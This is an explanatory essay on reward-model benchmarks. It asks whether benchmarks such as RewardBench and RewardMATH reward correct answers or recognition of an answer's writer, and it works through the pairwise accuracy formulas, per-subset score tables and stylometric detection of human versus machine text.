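# Do reward benchmarks measure correctness, or recognition of who wrote the answer?

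## What a reward benchmark scores, and how the writer of an answer can affect the score

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, also called a reward. A higher score is supposed to mean a better answer. Developers of language models use these scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat assistants, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without training the model further. Errors in the scores affect the answers users get in both cases, so developers want to test a reward model before they rely on it.

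A reward benchmark tests a reward model on a set of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The result is the share of prompts on which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. If a person wrote most of the preferred answers and a weak language model wrote most of the rejected ones, a reward model could do well by recognising the writer, even if it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

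### From pairs to scores, and from scores to accuracy

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The developer adds a small final layer that outputs a single number in place of a prediction of the next word, then trains the result on pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes an automatic checker, have marked one as preferred. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. In that model every contestant has a hidden positive strength, and contestant $i$ beats contestant $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, so that $r$ can be any number, gives the form that reward models use:

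$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $P(\cdot \mid x)$ is the probability of that preference given the prompt. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 3 and 1, the difference is 2, and the formula gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance of being preferred. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance.

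Training changes the model's parameters to reduce a penalty on each pair, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Adding ten to both scores does not change the penalty, which depends only on their difference, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

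The formula also has no term for why the rater preferred an answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt: one is cautious and admits uncertainty, and the other is shorter but leaves out a critical caveat. The label shows that the cautious answer won, but not how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity. A reward model has to infer some explanation from many such comparisons. According to the textbook, where the rejected answers come from determines which distinctions the model can learn. If they are all obviously bad, it may learn to prefer a format and learn very little about subtle truthfulness.

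A benchmark reuses the pair format without the training. RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, counts a win whenever the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. The share of wins is the pairwise accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

In this sum, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $w_i$ is 1 if the preferred answer in pair $i$ gets the higher score and 0 if it gets the lower one. The size of the lead does not matter, so a preferred answer that wins by 0.01 adds as much to the total as one that wins by 10. Ties need a separate rule, and *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts each as one half. Random guessing gives 50% on pairs, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly compares one right answer with three wrong ones, which lowers chance to 25%.

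### Four things the label can stand for

Take a short question. A shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount; what did it cost before? The right answer is $100, because $80 is 80% of the original price. A common mistake is to add 20% of $80 and get $96. Four possible answers:

| | Terse | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "100 dollars." | "A 20% discount leaves 80% of the price, so the original price was 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 dollars." |
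| Wrong | "96 dollars." | "To undo a 20% discount, we add 20% back. Since 20% of 80 is 16, the original price was 96 dollars." |

When a benchmark builder puts two of these answers side by side and marks one as preferred, the mark could mean that the answer is correct, which anyone can check with a little arithmetic. It could also mean that people chose that answer, and people do not always choose the correct one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, since a labeller may reward confidence even in a wrong answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that this happens because readers are more likely to believe a statement that sounds like confidently stated fact. A hurried annotator could well choose the polished $96 over the bare "100 dollars".

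Third, the mark may indicate good style. The annotator guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes a dataset of human preferences, list correctness and formatting separately as grounds for preferring an answer. Finally, the mark may only track who wrote the answer. Authorship is distinct from style because it is a fact about a text's history, and a schoolteacher and a language model could write the same sentence. However, style often reveals the writer.

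How much a label reveals depends on which answers the benchmark's builder pairs. If a polished right answer is paired with a terse wrong one, correctness and style favour the same text, so a reward model that scored answers only on whether they used full sentences would pass. If a terse right answer is paired with a polished wrong one, correctness and style favour different texts. If both are polished but only one is right, a model can pick the right one only by its correctness or by features that accompany it. If both are right, the label can reflect taste but not correctness.

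*RightDiff* (2026), a paper on training reward models, frames the general problem as which differences between two answers should determine the preference. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose comparing answers first on whether they follow the instruction, then on whether they are factually and logically correct, and on style only if they tie on both. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, the wrong answer "Barcelona" beats "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. Under this order, the terse "100 dollars" beats the polished $96. The order is reasonable for a mathematics benchmark, but many benchmarks measure something else. Malik and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by whether they measure correctness or agreement with a human or model judge, and a result on one kind does not carry over to the other.

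The training formula does not separate these meanings, and the model's output is called a reward in each case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a developer can train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the same penalty used for human preferences.

### When the writer and the label go together

The source of an answer is the person or language model that wrote it. A source cue is any feature of the text that reveals the source, such as length, formatting or a habitual turn of phrase. Benchmarks do not normally give the reward model the writer's name, so authorship can affect the score only through source cues.

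Many benchmarks draw the two answers in a pair from different sources, and one source may win much more often than the other. A pair is aligned if the preferred answer comes from the source that usually wins in that benchmark, and conflicting if the rejected answer does. Source-label alignment is the share of pairs that are aligned. With two sources, it ranges from 50%, where knowing the source doesn't help predict the preferred answer, to 100%, where the source alone predicts it in every pair.

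These terms come from older ones in image recognition. If nearly all the boats in a set of photographs are on water, a classifier can find boats by looking for water. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call an example "bias-aligned" when such an unintended rule classifies it correctly and "bias-conflicting" when it does not. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses the same terms and describes a dataset by its share of bias-conflicting examples. A source-label alignment of 90% means that 10% of the examples are bias-conflicting.

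Suppose a benchmark has 100 mathematics questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. A person wrote one of the two answers and a language model wrote the other. In 90 of the pairs, the person's answer is the right one. A rule that always chooses the person's answer scores 90% without checking any of the mathematics. A checker that works through each problem and picks the right answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, scores lower.

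| | Aligned pairs (90) | Conflicting pairs (10) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose the human text" | 90 right | 0 right | 90% |
| Checker, right 80% of the time | 72 right | 8 right | 80% |

The rule scores ten points higher than the checker on the benchmark. But the rule would not help a developer doing best-of-N sampling from a single language model, because all the candidates would have the same writer. The checker would still find right answers. If the person had written the right answer in only 50 of the 100 pairs, the rule would have scored 50% and the checker still 80%.

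The rule can also beat the checker without recognizing the writer perfectly. A detector that picks out the human text in 95% of pairs, with the same error rate on both kinds of pair, would score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. It would outscore the checker as long as its recognition rate stayed above 87.5%.

A real reward model is unlikely to be a pure case of either. A total of 90 right could mean 90 aligned pairs and no conflicting ones, 80 aligned pairs and all ten conflicting ones, or anything in between. Distinguishing the effect of source from that of correctness requires at least a separate count for each kind of pair.

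### The source-detection argument

The toy case shows that a high score without any checking is possible. To claim that it happens, on a particular benchmark and with a particular reward model, a critic needs an argument with several parts:

1. Labels follow source: in most pairs the preferred answer comes from the same writer or kind of writer.
2. The text reveals the source.
3. Someone can predict the labels without judging the answers.
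4. Reward models respond to source: their scores change with the writer, or with cues to the writer, when correctness stays the same.
5. Accuracy falls when source is held fixed, that is, when both answers in a pair come from the same writer.

The conclusion is that recognition of the writer accounts for part of the reward model's accuracy. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence, and it is easy to treat evidence for one premise as proof of the whole argument.

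Anyone with the authorship records can count how often the labels favor each source. If one source usually wins, a rule that picks answers by source would score well on the benchmark. This does not show that the builder made a mistake, since pairing a good mathematician with a weak language model would produce 90% alignment even if every label were correct. It also does not show what any reward model does. Nam and colleagues make a similar point about training data: a biased dataset need not produce a biased classifier, and they argue that the bias does harm only when the unintended feature is easier to learn than the intended one. A reward model scored on a benchmark was trained on other pairs, so it may even have learned to prefer the opposite source. A reward model that always scored machine text higher would get 10% in the toy case.

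A reward model can recognise who wrote an answer only if some feature of the writing distinguishes the person from the language model. But the presence of that information in the text is weak evidence that the reward model uses it. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks face the same problem with probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a successful probe does not show that the network relies on the property when it produces its output. Similarly, a reward model could detect who wrote an answer and still score it on correctness.

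A partial-input baseline tests whether labels can be predicted without judging the answers. It is a predictor denied part of the input that the task is supposed to require. A content-blind probe is a strict version that sees only facts about an answer, such as its length or source, and never its text. If such a baseline succeeds, the dataset is what *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) calls "cheatable". The baseline's success does not show that a given model cheats, as Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. (NLI, natural language inference, means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.) Success also does not show that source predicts the label, since length might do so even among answers by a single writer.

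Feng and colleagues point out that even if such a predictor fails, the benchmark may still contain a giveaway that is visible only in the full input. Suppose the longer answer always wins, but typical lengths vary widely from question to question. A predictor that sees only one answer's length at a time might do poorly, while a reward model that scores both answers could fully exploit the pattern.

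Evidence that reward models respond to an answer's source comes closer to the mechanism. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) study benchmarks that ask a language model which step caused a failure, and they test separately whether a cue is predictive and whether the model uses it. To test use, they alter the cue while leaving the error where it is. The equivalent test for a reward model is to rewrite the answer "100 dollars" in another writer's style and see whether its score changes. A change shows that the model is sensitive to the style, provided the rewrite did not also improve the explanation. It does not show how many pairs that sensitivity decides. A bonus of 0.3 for human-sounding prose changes no result where correct answers lead by 2, but could reverse many where they lead by 0.1.

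The most direct evidence is a fall in accuracy when both answers in a pair come from the same model, which we would expect if the scores had depended partly on recognizing the writer. A serious alternative explanation is that these pairs may be harder. Tan and colleagues take both answers from the same model because differences in ability between models can make the wrong answer too easy to spot, and differences in style let a judge rely on superficial features. Using a single model removes both problems at once, so the size of the drop can't show how much each contributed. A contrast set, whose pairs differ in correctness and as little as possible in anything else, narrows the possible explanations, but its pairs may also be harder because the answers are so similar.

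The premises must also all be true of the same benchmark and the same reward model. If labels on one benchmark favour human writers, and a reward model tested on another gives extra points to machine-written prose, both findings may be sound but the argument still fails, because that bias would lower the reward model's score on the first benchmark.

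## Benchmarks whose right and wrong answers come from different writers

The first RewardBench, from 2024, is the best-documented case of the first premise, that right and wrong answers come from different writers. Its four main parts (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) hold about 3,000 pairs, which Lambert and colleagues took mostly from older datasets. Newer benchmarks have replaced it, and its reward models are old, but it is still useful because it tested the same 80 or so models on several kinds of pair that differ in who wrote each answer.

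### Who wrote each side of RewardBench

| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo | Alpaca 7B |
| Chat: AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B | Guanaco 13B |
| Chat: AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Davinci003 |
| Chat: MT-Bench Easy and Medium | 68 | Many models; GPT-4 rated these answers 9 or 10 | Many models; GPT-4 rated these answers 1 to 5 |
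| Chat Hard: MT-Bench Hard | 37 | Many models; rated 7 or 8 | Mostly the same models; rated 5 or 6 |
| Chat Hard: LLMBar Natural | 100 | Unknown: older benchmark text with human editing | Unknown, likewise |
| Chat Hard: LLMBar adversarial | 319 | Unknown: a mix of model text and human editing | Unknown, often an answer to a slightly different question |
| Safety: refusals | 200 | GPT-3.5 | Dolphin 2.0 Mistral 7B |
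| Safety: XSTest and Do Not Answer | 540 | Several models | Several models |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | People | A fine-tuned GPT-4 |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | A working program | Nearly the same program, with a bug |

In the AlpacaEval, refusal and mathematics subsets, one writer (or, for mathematics, one kind of writer) supplied every preferred answer and another supplied every rejected one, so source-label alignment is 100% within each subset. Together they contain 937 pairs, nearly a third of the benchmark.

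The problem arises even with careful labelling. For the AlpacaEval subsets, Lambert and colleagues picked models whose win rates against a common reference model were far apart, such as 97.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 26.5% for Alpaca 7B. People then read the pairs and removed those where the preferred answer was wrong or ignored clear formatting instructions. This improves the labels, but it doesn't make Alpaca's answer the preferred one in the occasional pair where it is better.

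In the refusal subsets, the alignment between writer and label hardly matters. Every preferred answer declines a dangerous or offensive request and every rejected answer complies, so a reward model can get the label from what the answer does, and recognising Dolphin's prose would add nothing.

The winning source also changes from subset to subset. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answer in all 100 easy chat pairs, while a fine-tuned GPT-4 wrote the losing answer in all 447 mathematics pairs. A reward model that simply gave higher scores to GPT-4's writing would do very well on the first set and terribly on the second. A single alignment figure for the whole benchmark would average out these differences, so it makes more sense to count alignment separately for each subset.

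MT-Bench shows that benchmark builders can avoid most of the problem. Its pairs come from sorting individual answers by rating, regardless of which model wrote them. In the Hard subset, 15 of the 20 models on the rejected side also appear on the preferred side. However, the labels depend on GPT-4's ratings, and Lambert and colleagues report that most of these pairs differ in style, such as a short answer against a long one.

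### Scores on different kinds of pair

The reward model Starling-RM-34B scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard. We would expect this gap if the model had relied on differences between writers, because many Chat pairs set a strong model against a weak one, while many of Chat Hard's LLMBar pairs are similar in style. But Chat Hard is also harder. In LLMBar's Neighbor subset, for example, the rejected answer responds to a closely related instruction, so a reward model has to detect that the answer is to a different question.

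The detailed scores are more informative than the averages. Here is Starling next to Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters:

| Pairs | Starling-RM-34B | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 100.0% | 25.3% |
| MT-Bench Hard | 91.9% | 45.9% |
| LLMBar Natural | 91.0% | 58.0% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 31.3% | 75.4% |
| All of Chat | 96.9% | 35.5% |
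| All of Chat Hard | 57.2% | 62.9% |

Starling chose the right answer in 42 of Neighbor's 134 pairs, or 31.3%. Difficulty can't easily explain a score that far below 50%, because a model that can't tell two answers apart has to guess and would get about half right. Something about the wrong answers made Starling rate them higher. This may be partly by design, because LLMBar's adversarial pairs were written to fool language models acting as judges.

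Difficulty also can't explain why the tiny Qwen model scored higher on the hard part than on the easy part. On the easy part, it rated Alpaca 7B's answer above GPT-4 Turbo's in 91 of 100 pairs. On Neighbor, in the hard part, it scored higher than a model almost 70 times its size. These results make more sense if the two subsets reward opposite preferences.

The Qwen scores may not reflect what Qwen learned to prefer. Qwen was not trained to output a score, so the benchmark derives one from its training by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score measures how much more probable an answer became compared with a reference model, usually the model before this training. Lambert and colleagues found that using the wrong reference model can bring accuracy down to about chance, and they list the Qwen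 chat models among those whose documentation doesn't clearly name the reference. But a wrong reference that only brought accuracy down to chance would not explain Qwen's 9%, which is far enough below chance that its cause must be systematic.

The code pairs are a rough control because the two programs often differ in only one or two tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which leaves very little text to identify a writer by. Starling still averaged 91.7% over the six programming languages, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top model on the benchmark, averaged 96.1%. A reward model might achieve this by detecting an improbable token or recalling a published solution, without working out what the program does, but neither shortcut involves recognising the writer. The better reward models in 2024 were therefore already doing more than detecting source.

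### The mathematics pairs

The suspicion is much stronger for mathematics. Lambert and colleagues took competition problems from MATH and used the human-written reference solutions as the preferred answers. The rejected answers are faulty solutions by a fine-tuned GPT-4, taken from PRM800K, a dataset of model-written solutions to MATH problems. They kept only problems on which the model had made an error. No pair contains a correct machine solution or an incorrect human one, so the subset cannot distinguish a preference for correct solutions from a preference for human-written ones.

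The subset's influence is also disproportionate to its size, because RewardBench gives mathematics and code equal weight within Reasoning despite having more than twice as many code pairs. These 447 mathematics pairs determine about a ninth of a model's final score.

Lambert and colleagues themselves warned that formats in the reasoning part might contain spurious correlations. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, made this their main criticism: the preferred and rejected solutions differ in how they present the work. People often skip steps, and language models tend to write them out. Suppose the problem is to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. A person might write:

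> 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, so x = 17.

A language model might write:

> First, we distribute the 3 on the left side, which gives 3x − 4 = 2x + 5. Next, we subtract 2x from both sides, which gives x − 4 = 5. Finally, we add 4 to both sides, which gives x = 9.

The model failed to multiply the 4 by 3. A reward model could detect that mistake, or it could rely on the fact that one solution is a single line and the other explains every step. In this subset, choosing the solution that skips steps would often work.

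The scores suggest that some reward models had a rule of this kind, and that others had its opposite:

| Model | Mathematics pairs | Code pairs (average of six languages) |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 96.1% |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1% | 60.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 85.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (as a judge) | 67.3% | 98.1% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B | 36.2% | 86.3% |
| Starling-RM-7B | 34.9% | 81.1% |
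| OpenLLaMA 3B (hh_rlhf) | 10.7% | 54.9% |
| Beaver 7B reward | 8.7% | 60.5% |

A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters is very unlikely to be 28 points better than GPT-4 Turbo at checking competition mathematics. On code, where the right and wrong answers differed in little except the bug, the small model did only somewhat better than guessing. Its higher mathematics score most likely came from a learned preference that happened to favour the human solutions.

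Label errors make the very high scores look even stranger. The project page of *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* cites a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect. Those annotations mark individual steps, so the share of "wrong" solutions that are actually correct could be much smaller. If it were 10%, a perfect checker would score about 95%, because it would have to guess on the 10% of pairs where both solutions are correct, but a detector of human writing could still score 100%.

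### When a source cue lowers the score

Of the 81 models in the reasoning results, 22 scored below 50% on the mathematics pairs. A lack of mathematical ability alone does not explain such scores, because a model with no ability and no bias would get about half the pairs right. Beaver 7B got 39 of 447 right. To be wrong that consistently, it must have responded to something that nearly always separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones. Reversing its choices would raise its score to 91.3%, well above GPT-4 Turbo's.

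(The very lowest figure, 4.3% for a DeBERTa reward model, is hard to trust. The same model has 0.6% on C++ and 100% on Python, which looks more like a fault in the test than a preference.)

A reward model that favors fully worked solutions will tend to score the machine's wrong answer above the person's right one, even if it is good at finding errors. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral picked the working program in 86.3% of code pairs and the correct solution in 36.2% of mathematics pairs. Finding a bug in a program and finding a mistake in a proof are different skills, but a model that only lacked the second skill would score near 50% on mathematics.

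Middling scores are therefore hard to interpret. Claude 3 Opus, acting as a judge, scored 61.1% on mathematics and 96.3% on code. The mathematics score may be lower because competition mathematics was hard for it in 2024, or because it often found the mistake but also marked down human-written solutions for skipping steps.

The same thing happened with code when the two programs really did have different writers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) started with 310 competition programming problems that had correct solutions, and had GPT-4 write solutions until every problem also had a failing one. Language-model judges asked to pick the better program in each pair chose the correct one only 26% to 42% of the time. When the judges could run the code, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for one based on GPT-3.5 Turbo,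 and from 38% to 72% for one using a more elaborate prompt called ArenaHard.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured text resembling their own output, since the judges were GPT models too. But a judge may also make the same mistake as GPT-4 when working through a problem, in which case GPT-4's faulty program will look right to it regardless of its style. Running the code would help in both cases, so we can't tell from the improvement which explanation is correct.

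A score below chance also doesn't prove that the cue was authorship. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues report that minor changes to the input can push strong reward models well below chance. For Beaver, the cue might be the number of steps, the length, or the layout of the equations. In the mathematics pairs, all of these would vary with the writer, so we can't separate their effects using the scores alone.

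### Rewriting the human solution

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, RewardMATH, to remove this difference in presentation. It uses problems from the same 500-problem subset of MATH, but each correct answer is GPT-4's rewrite of the human solution, with the steps written out. In the example above, GPT-4 would explain the multiplication, the subtraction and the addition in turn and arrive at 17, so the reward model could no longer identify the right solution by its missing steps.

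RewardMATH also replaces the single wrong answer with nine, written by several different models. A reward model gets the problem right only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. Random scoring would succeed 10% of the time.

The results were much lower. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists scores on both benchmarks, some from the RewardMATH paper and some from its own tests. ArmoRM's score fell from 98.7% to 20.5%. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues changed the number of rival answers as well as the writer.

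Suppose a reward model ranks a correct answer above any one wrong answer with probability $p$, and suppose its errors against different wrong answers are independent. Its chance of beating all nine is then

$$P(\text{correct answer ranks first}) = p^9$$

If $p$ is 0.88, this gives $0.88^9$, or about 32%. A good pairwise accuracy becomes a score that looks poor, even though neither the model nor the kind of answer it judges has changed. The middle column of the table below applies the formula to each model's RewardBench score to give the RewardMATH score we would expect if only the number of rivals had changed.

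| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics pairs | Expected against nine rivals | RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4% | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7% | 88.9% | 20.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 75.1% | 22.2% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 95.1% | 63.6% | 34.0% |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 62.4% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5% | 11.3% | 51.3% |
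| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6% | 50.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0% | 69.1% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1% | 76.7% | 68.9% |
| Random scores | 50.0% | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The models fall into groups that are not visible in the raw scores. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a mathematics specialist, scored almost exactly what the formula predicts, so the extra rivals are enough to explain its apparent fall of 27 points. The general-purpose reward models ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward scored more than 50 points below the prediction, although ArmoRM had outscored the Qwen model on the original pairs.

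The independence assumption is unreliable, as the last row shows. It predicts that a correct answer scored at random would beat nine rivals 0.2% of the time, but the true figure is 10%. All nine comparisons use the same score for the correct answer, so an unusually high or low score affects them all. Under the more realistic assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width, a pairwise accuracy of 88% gives about 56% against nine rivals. The extra rivals would then explain even less of ArmoRM's fall, which makes its result look worse.

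If ArmoRM still ranked each wrong answer above the right one only 1.3% of the time, it would make at least one such error among the nine comparisons on at most 9 × 1.3%, or 11.7%, of problems, whether or not its errors were independent. It would then score at least 88.3% on RewardMATH. It scored 20.5%, so its pairwise accuracy must have fallen. That score limits its average accuracy against a single wrong answer to about 91%. The average would be 84% if errors were independent, and about 64% if scores followed bell curves.

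### What the rewrite leaves unsettled

Even if a fall in pairwise accuracy were proven, it could have more than one cause. The rewrite may have removed a cue that helped ArmoRM. But the wrong answers are also different, and some may contain subtler mistakes than the fine-tuned GPT-4 made. The problems are a less likely cause because both benchmarks draw on the same 500, which makes this a better comparison than the one between Chat and Chat Hard, where everything changed.

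Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B is good evidence that presentation mattered. It is a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step. It was the worst of these models on the human-written solutions, but on RewardMATH it did better than all five models above it in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that the human solutions lacked the steps it needed. It scored 51.3% on RewardMATH. The formula exaggerates how surprising that score is, but even with bell curves we would expect only about 38%. If the new wrong answers had just been harder for every model, this one should have done worse than expected.

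The cleanest way to separate the changes would be to keep single pairs and replace only the human solution. Findeis and colleagues tested judges that compare two answers at a time on RewardMATH, and their code-running judge did better than the plain ArenaHard one. But they were testing whether tools help a judge, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of replacing the human solution.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, which introduced RewardMATH, came closer by combining preferred and rejected solutions from the two benchmarks. According to its project page, it tested which combinations best predicted how well a language model did after optimisation against each reward model. It concluded that prediction improved when the solutions differed less in presentation and when there were more rejected solutions to compare. That supports the redesign, but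 because the test measured only prediction, it doesn't show how many of ArmoRM's lost points came from the missing human style.

RewardMATH seems to depend more on mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their MATH and RewardMATH scores. With only eight models, the true correlation could be much lower, and some of it may reflect model size, since larger models tend to do better at most things. Still, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model, one of the best on the original mathematics pairs, did worse on RewardMATH than the newer version of Beaver, which had been at the bottom on those pairs.

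But the new benchmark still has source-label alignment. GPT-4 wrote the text of every correct answer, and a range of models wrote the wrong ones. If GPT-4 wrote few or none of the wrong answers, "choose the GPT-4 text" would be nearly as good a rule as "choose the human text" was before. The GPT-4 rule is probably harder to follow, because GPT-4's worked solutions look more like those of other models than a person's terse ones do. The low scores suggest that most of these reward models did not follow it, though a future one trained on a lot of GPT-4 text might.

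Later benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, do more to keep the writer constant. Liu and colleagues instead mixed the writers in their own benchmark, AceMath-RewardBench, for which eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem. The test draws eight of the 64 solutions at random, checks whether the one the reward model scores highest is correct, and averages the results over 100 draws. Knowing which model wrote a solution still gives some information about whether it is correct, because the stronger models are right more often, but every model can be right or wrong.

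On the same 500 MATH problems, Internlm2-7b-reward chose a correct solution 79.0% of the time, and a newer version of Skywork-Reward did so 74.2% of the time. Taking the most common final answer among the eight solutions, without a reward model, gave 83.1%. The reward model from Liu and colleagues reached 86.7%, out of a possible 91.8%. However, four of the eight models that wrote the test solutions had also written solutions for its training data, so familiarity with those writers gave it an advantage.

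## How reliably the text reveals its source

People wrote every correct solution in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and a language model wrote every faulty one. A reward model could exploit that only if the two kinds of solution read differently. The second premise of the source-detection argument is that they do. This premise is probably the easiest to test, because scholars were identifying the writers of anonymous and disputed texts long before reward models existed. Their method, stylometry, measures habits of style.

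### Identifying a writer by counting words

Suppose a person and a language model both explain why leaves change colour in autumn. The person writes:

> The yellow is not new. It is there all summer, but the green hides it until the green breaks down.

The model writes:

> Leaves change colour because chlorophyll breaks down in autumn, revealing yellow and orange pigments, and creating vibrant and beautiful displays.

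Both answers are 20 words long. We start by counting things that have little to do with leaves, such as small common words, sentence length and punctuation:

| Feature | Person's answer | Model's answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" per 100 words | 5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| "and" per 100 words | 0 | 15 | −0.2 |
| Words per sentence | 10 | 20 | −0.1 |
| Commas per 100 words | 5 | 10 | −0.1 |

Each answer is now a vector, or list of numbers: (5, 0, 10, 5) for the person and (0, 15, 20, 10) for the model. We fit a classifier to the vectors of many answers whose writers we know. A common choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results and a constant. It then turns the total into a probability with the same function $\sigma$ as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training finds the weights that best fit the known writers.

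The weights in the table are invented, and the constant is 3. The person's answer scores 3 + 1 − 0 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, which means a 92% probability that a person wrote it. The model's answer scores 3 + 0 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −3, which means a probability of about 5%.

Finally, we test the classifier on new answers. Its accuracy is the share it attributes correctly. For example, if a person's answer about tides has the vector (0, 5, 18, 5), its total is −0.3 and the probability that a person wrote it is 43%, so the classifier wrongly attributes it to the model.

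"Not" and "and" are function words, which do grammatical work and carry little content. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, give two reasons for using them: they are frequent enough to measure, and they depend less on the topic. The word "chlorophyll" would separate the two answers about leaves but would not help with answers about tides. Dentella and colleagues compared 100 texts by people with 100 by ChatGPT-3.5 on the same topics, using only 27 function words. The two groups differed clearly, with "not" and "that" more typical of people and "and" more typical of ChatGPT. The main ways in which the texts varied were found by principal component analysis, which doesn't use information about who wrote each text, so the difference must have been large.

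Function words alone don't always identify a writer. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained only on function words reliably learned the writing habits of five out of eight authors. Content words also carried information about the author.

The test answers also need to come from prompts that the classifier hasn't seen. Suppose each writer answered the leaves question ten times and we split the answers at random. A classifier that counts content words could learn in training that "chlorophyll" indicates the model wrote the answer, then score well on the remaining leaf answers without learning anything about how each writer writes. Keeping all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

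### People against language models

The best test of whether human and machine answers differ comes from Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*. They studied whether training on human preferences makes language models write less like people, which they call the "Turing-test gap". They trained a classifier to distinguish human answers from those of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The data consisted of 854 pairs of answers to questions from Reddit, 832 from StackExchange and 387 from LFQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

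The classifier, a neural network called DeBERTa-v3-large, received only the text of each answer. Yuan and colleagues divided the prompts into five parts, trained the classifier on three, used the fourth to choose its best version, and tested it on the fifth. They rotated the parts so that every prompt was in the test set once.

The models' answers were about twice as long as people's, which would have made the source easy to guess, so the researchers cut the compared answers to the same number of words, up to 192, and discarded very short ones. The classifier still achieved an AUC above 0.99. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen human answer gets a higher "human" score than a randomly chosen machine answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cutting the text may leave a small cue, because a short human answer can end with a full stop while the machine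 answer is cut off mid-sentence, but this seems unlikely to explain most of such a high AUC.

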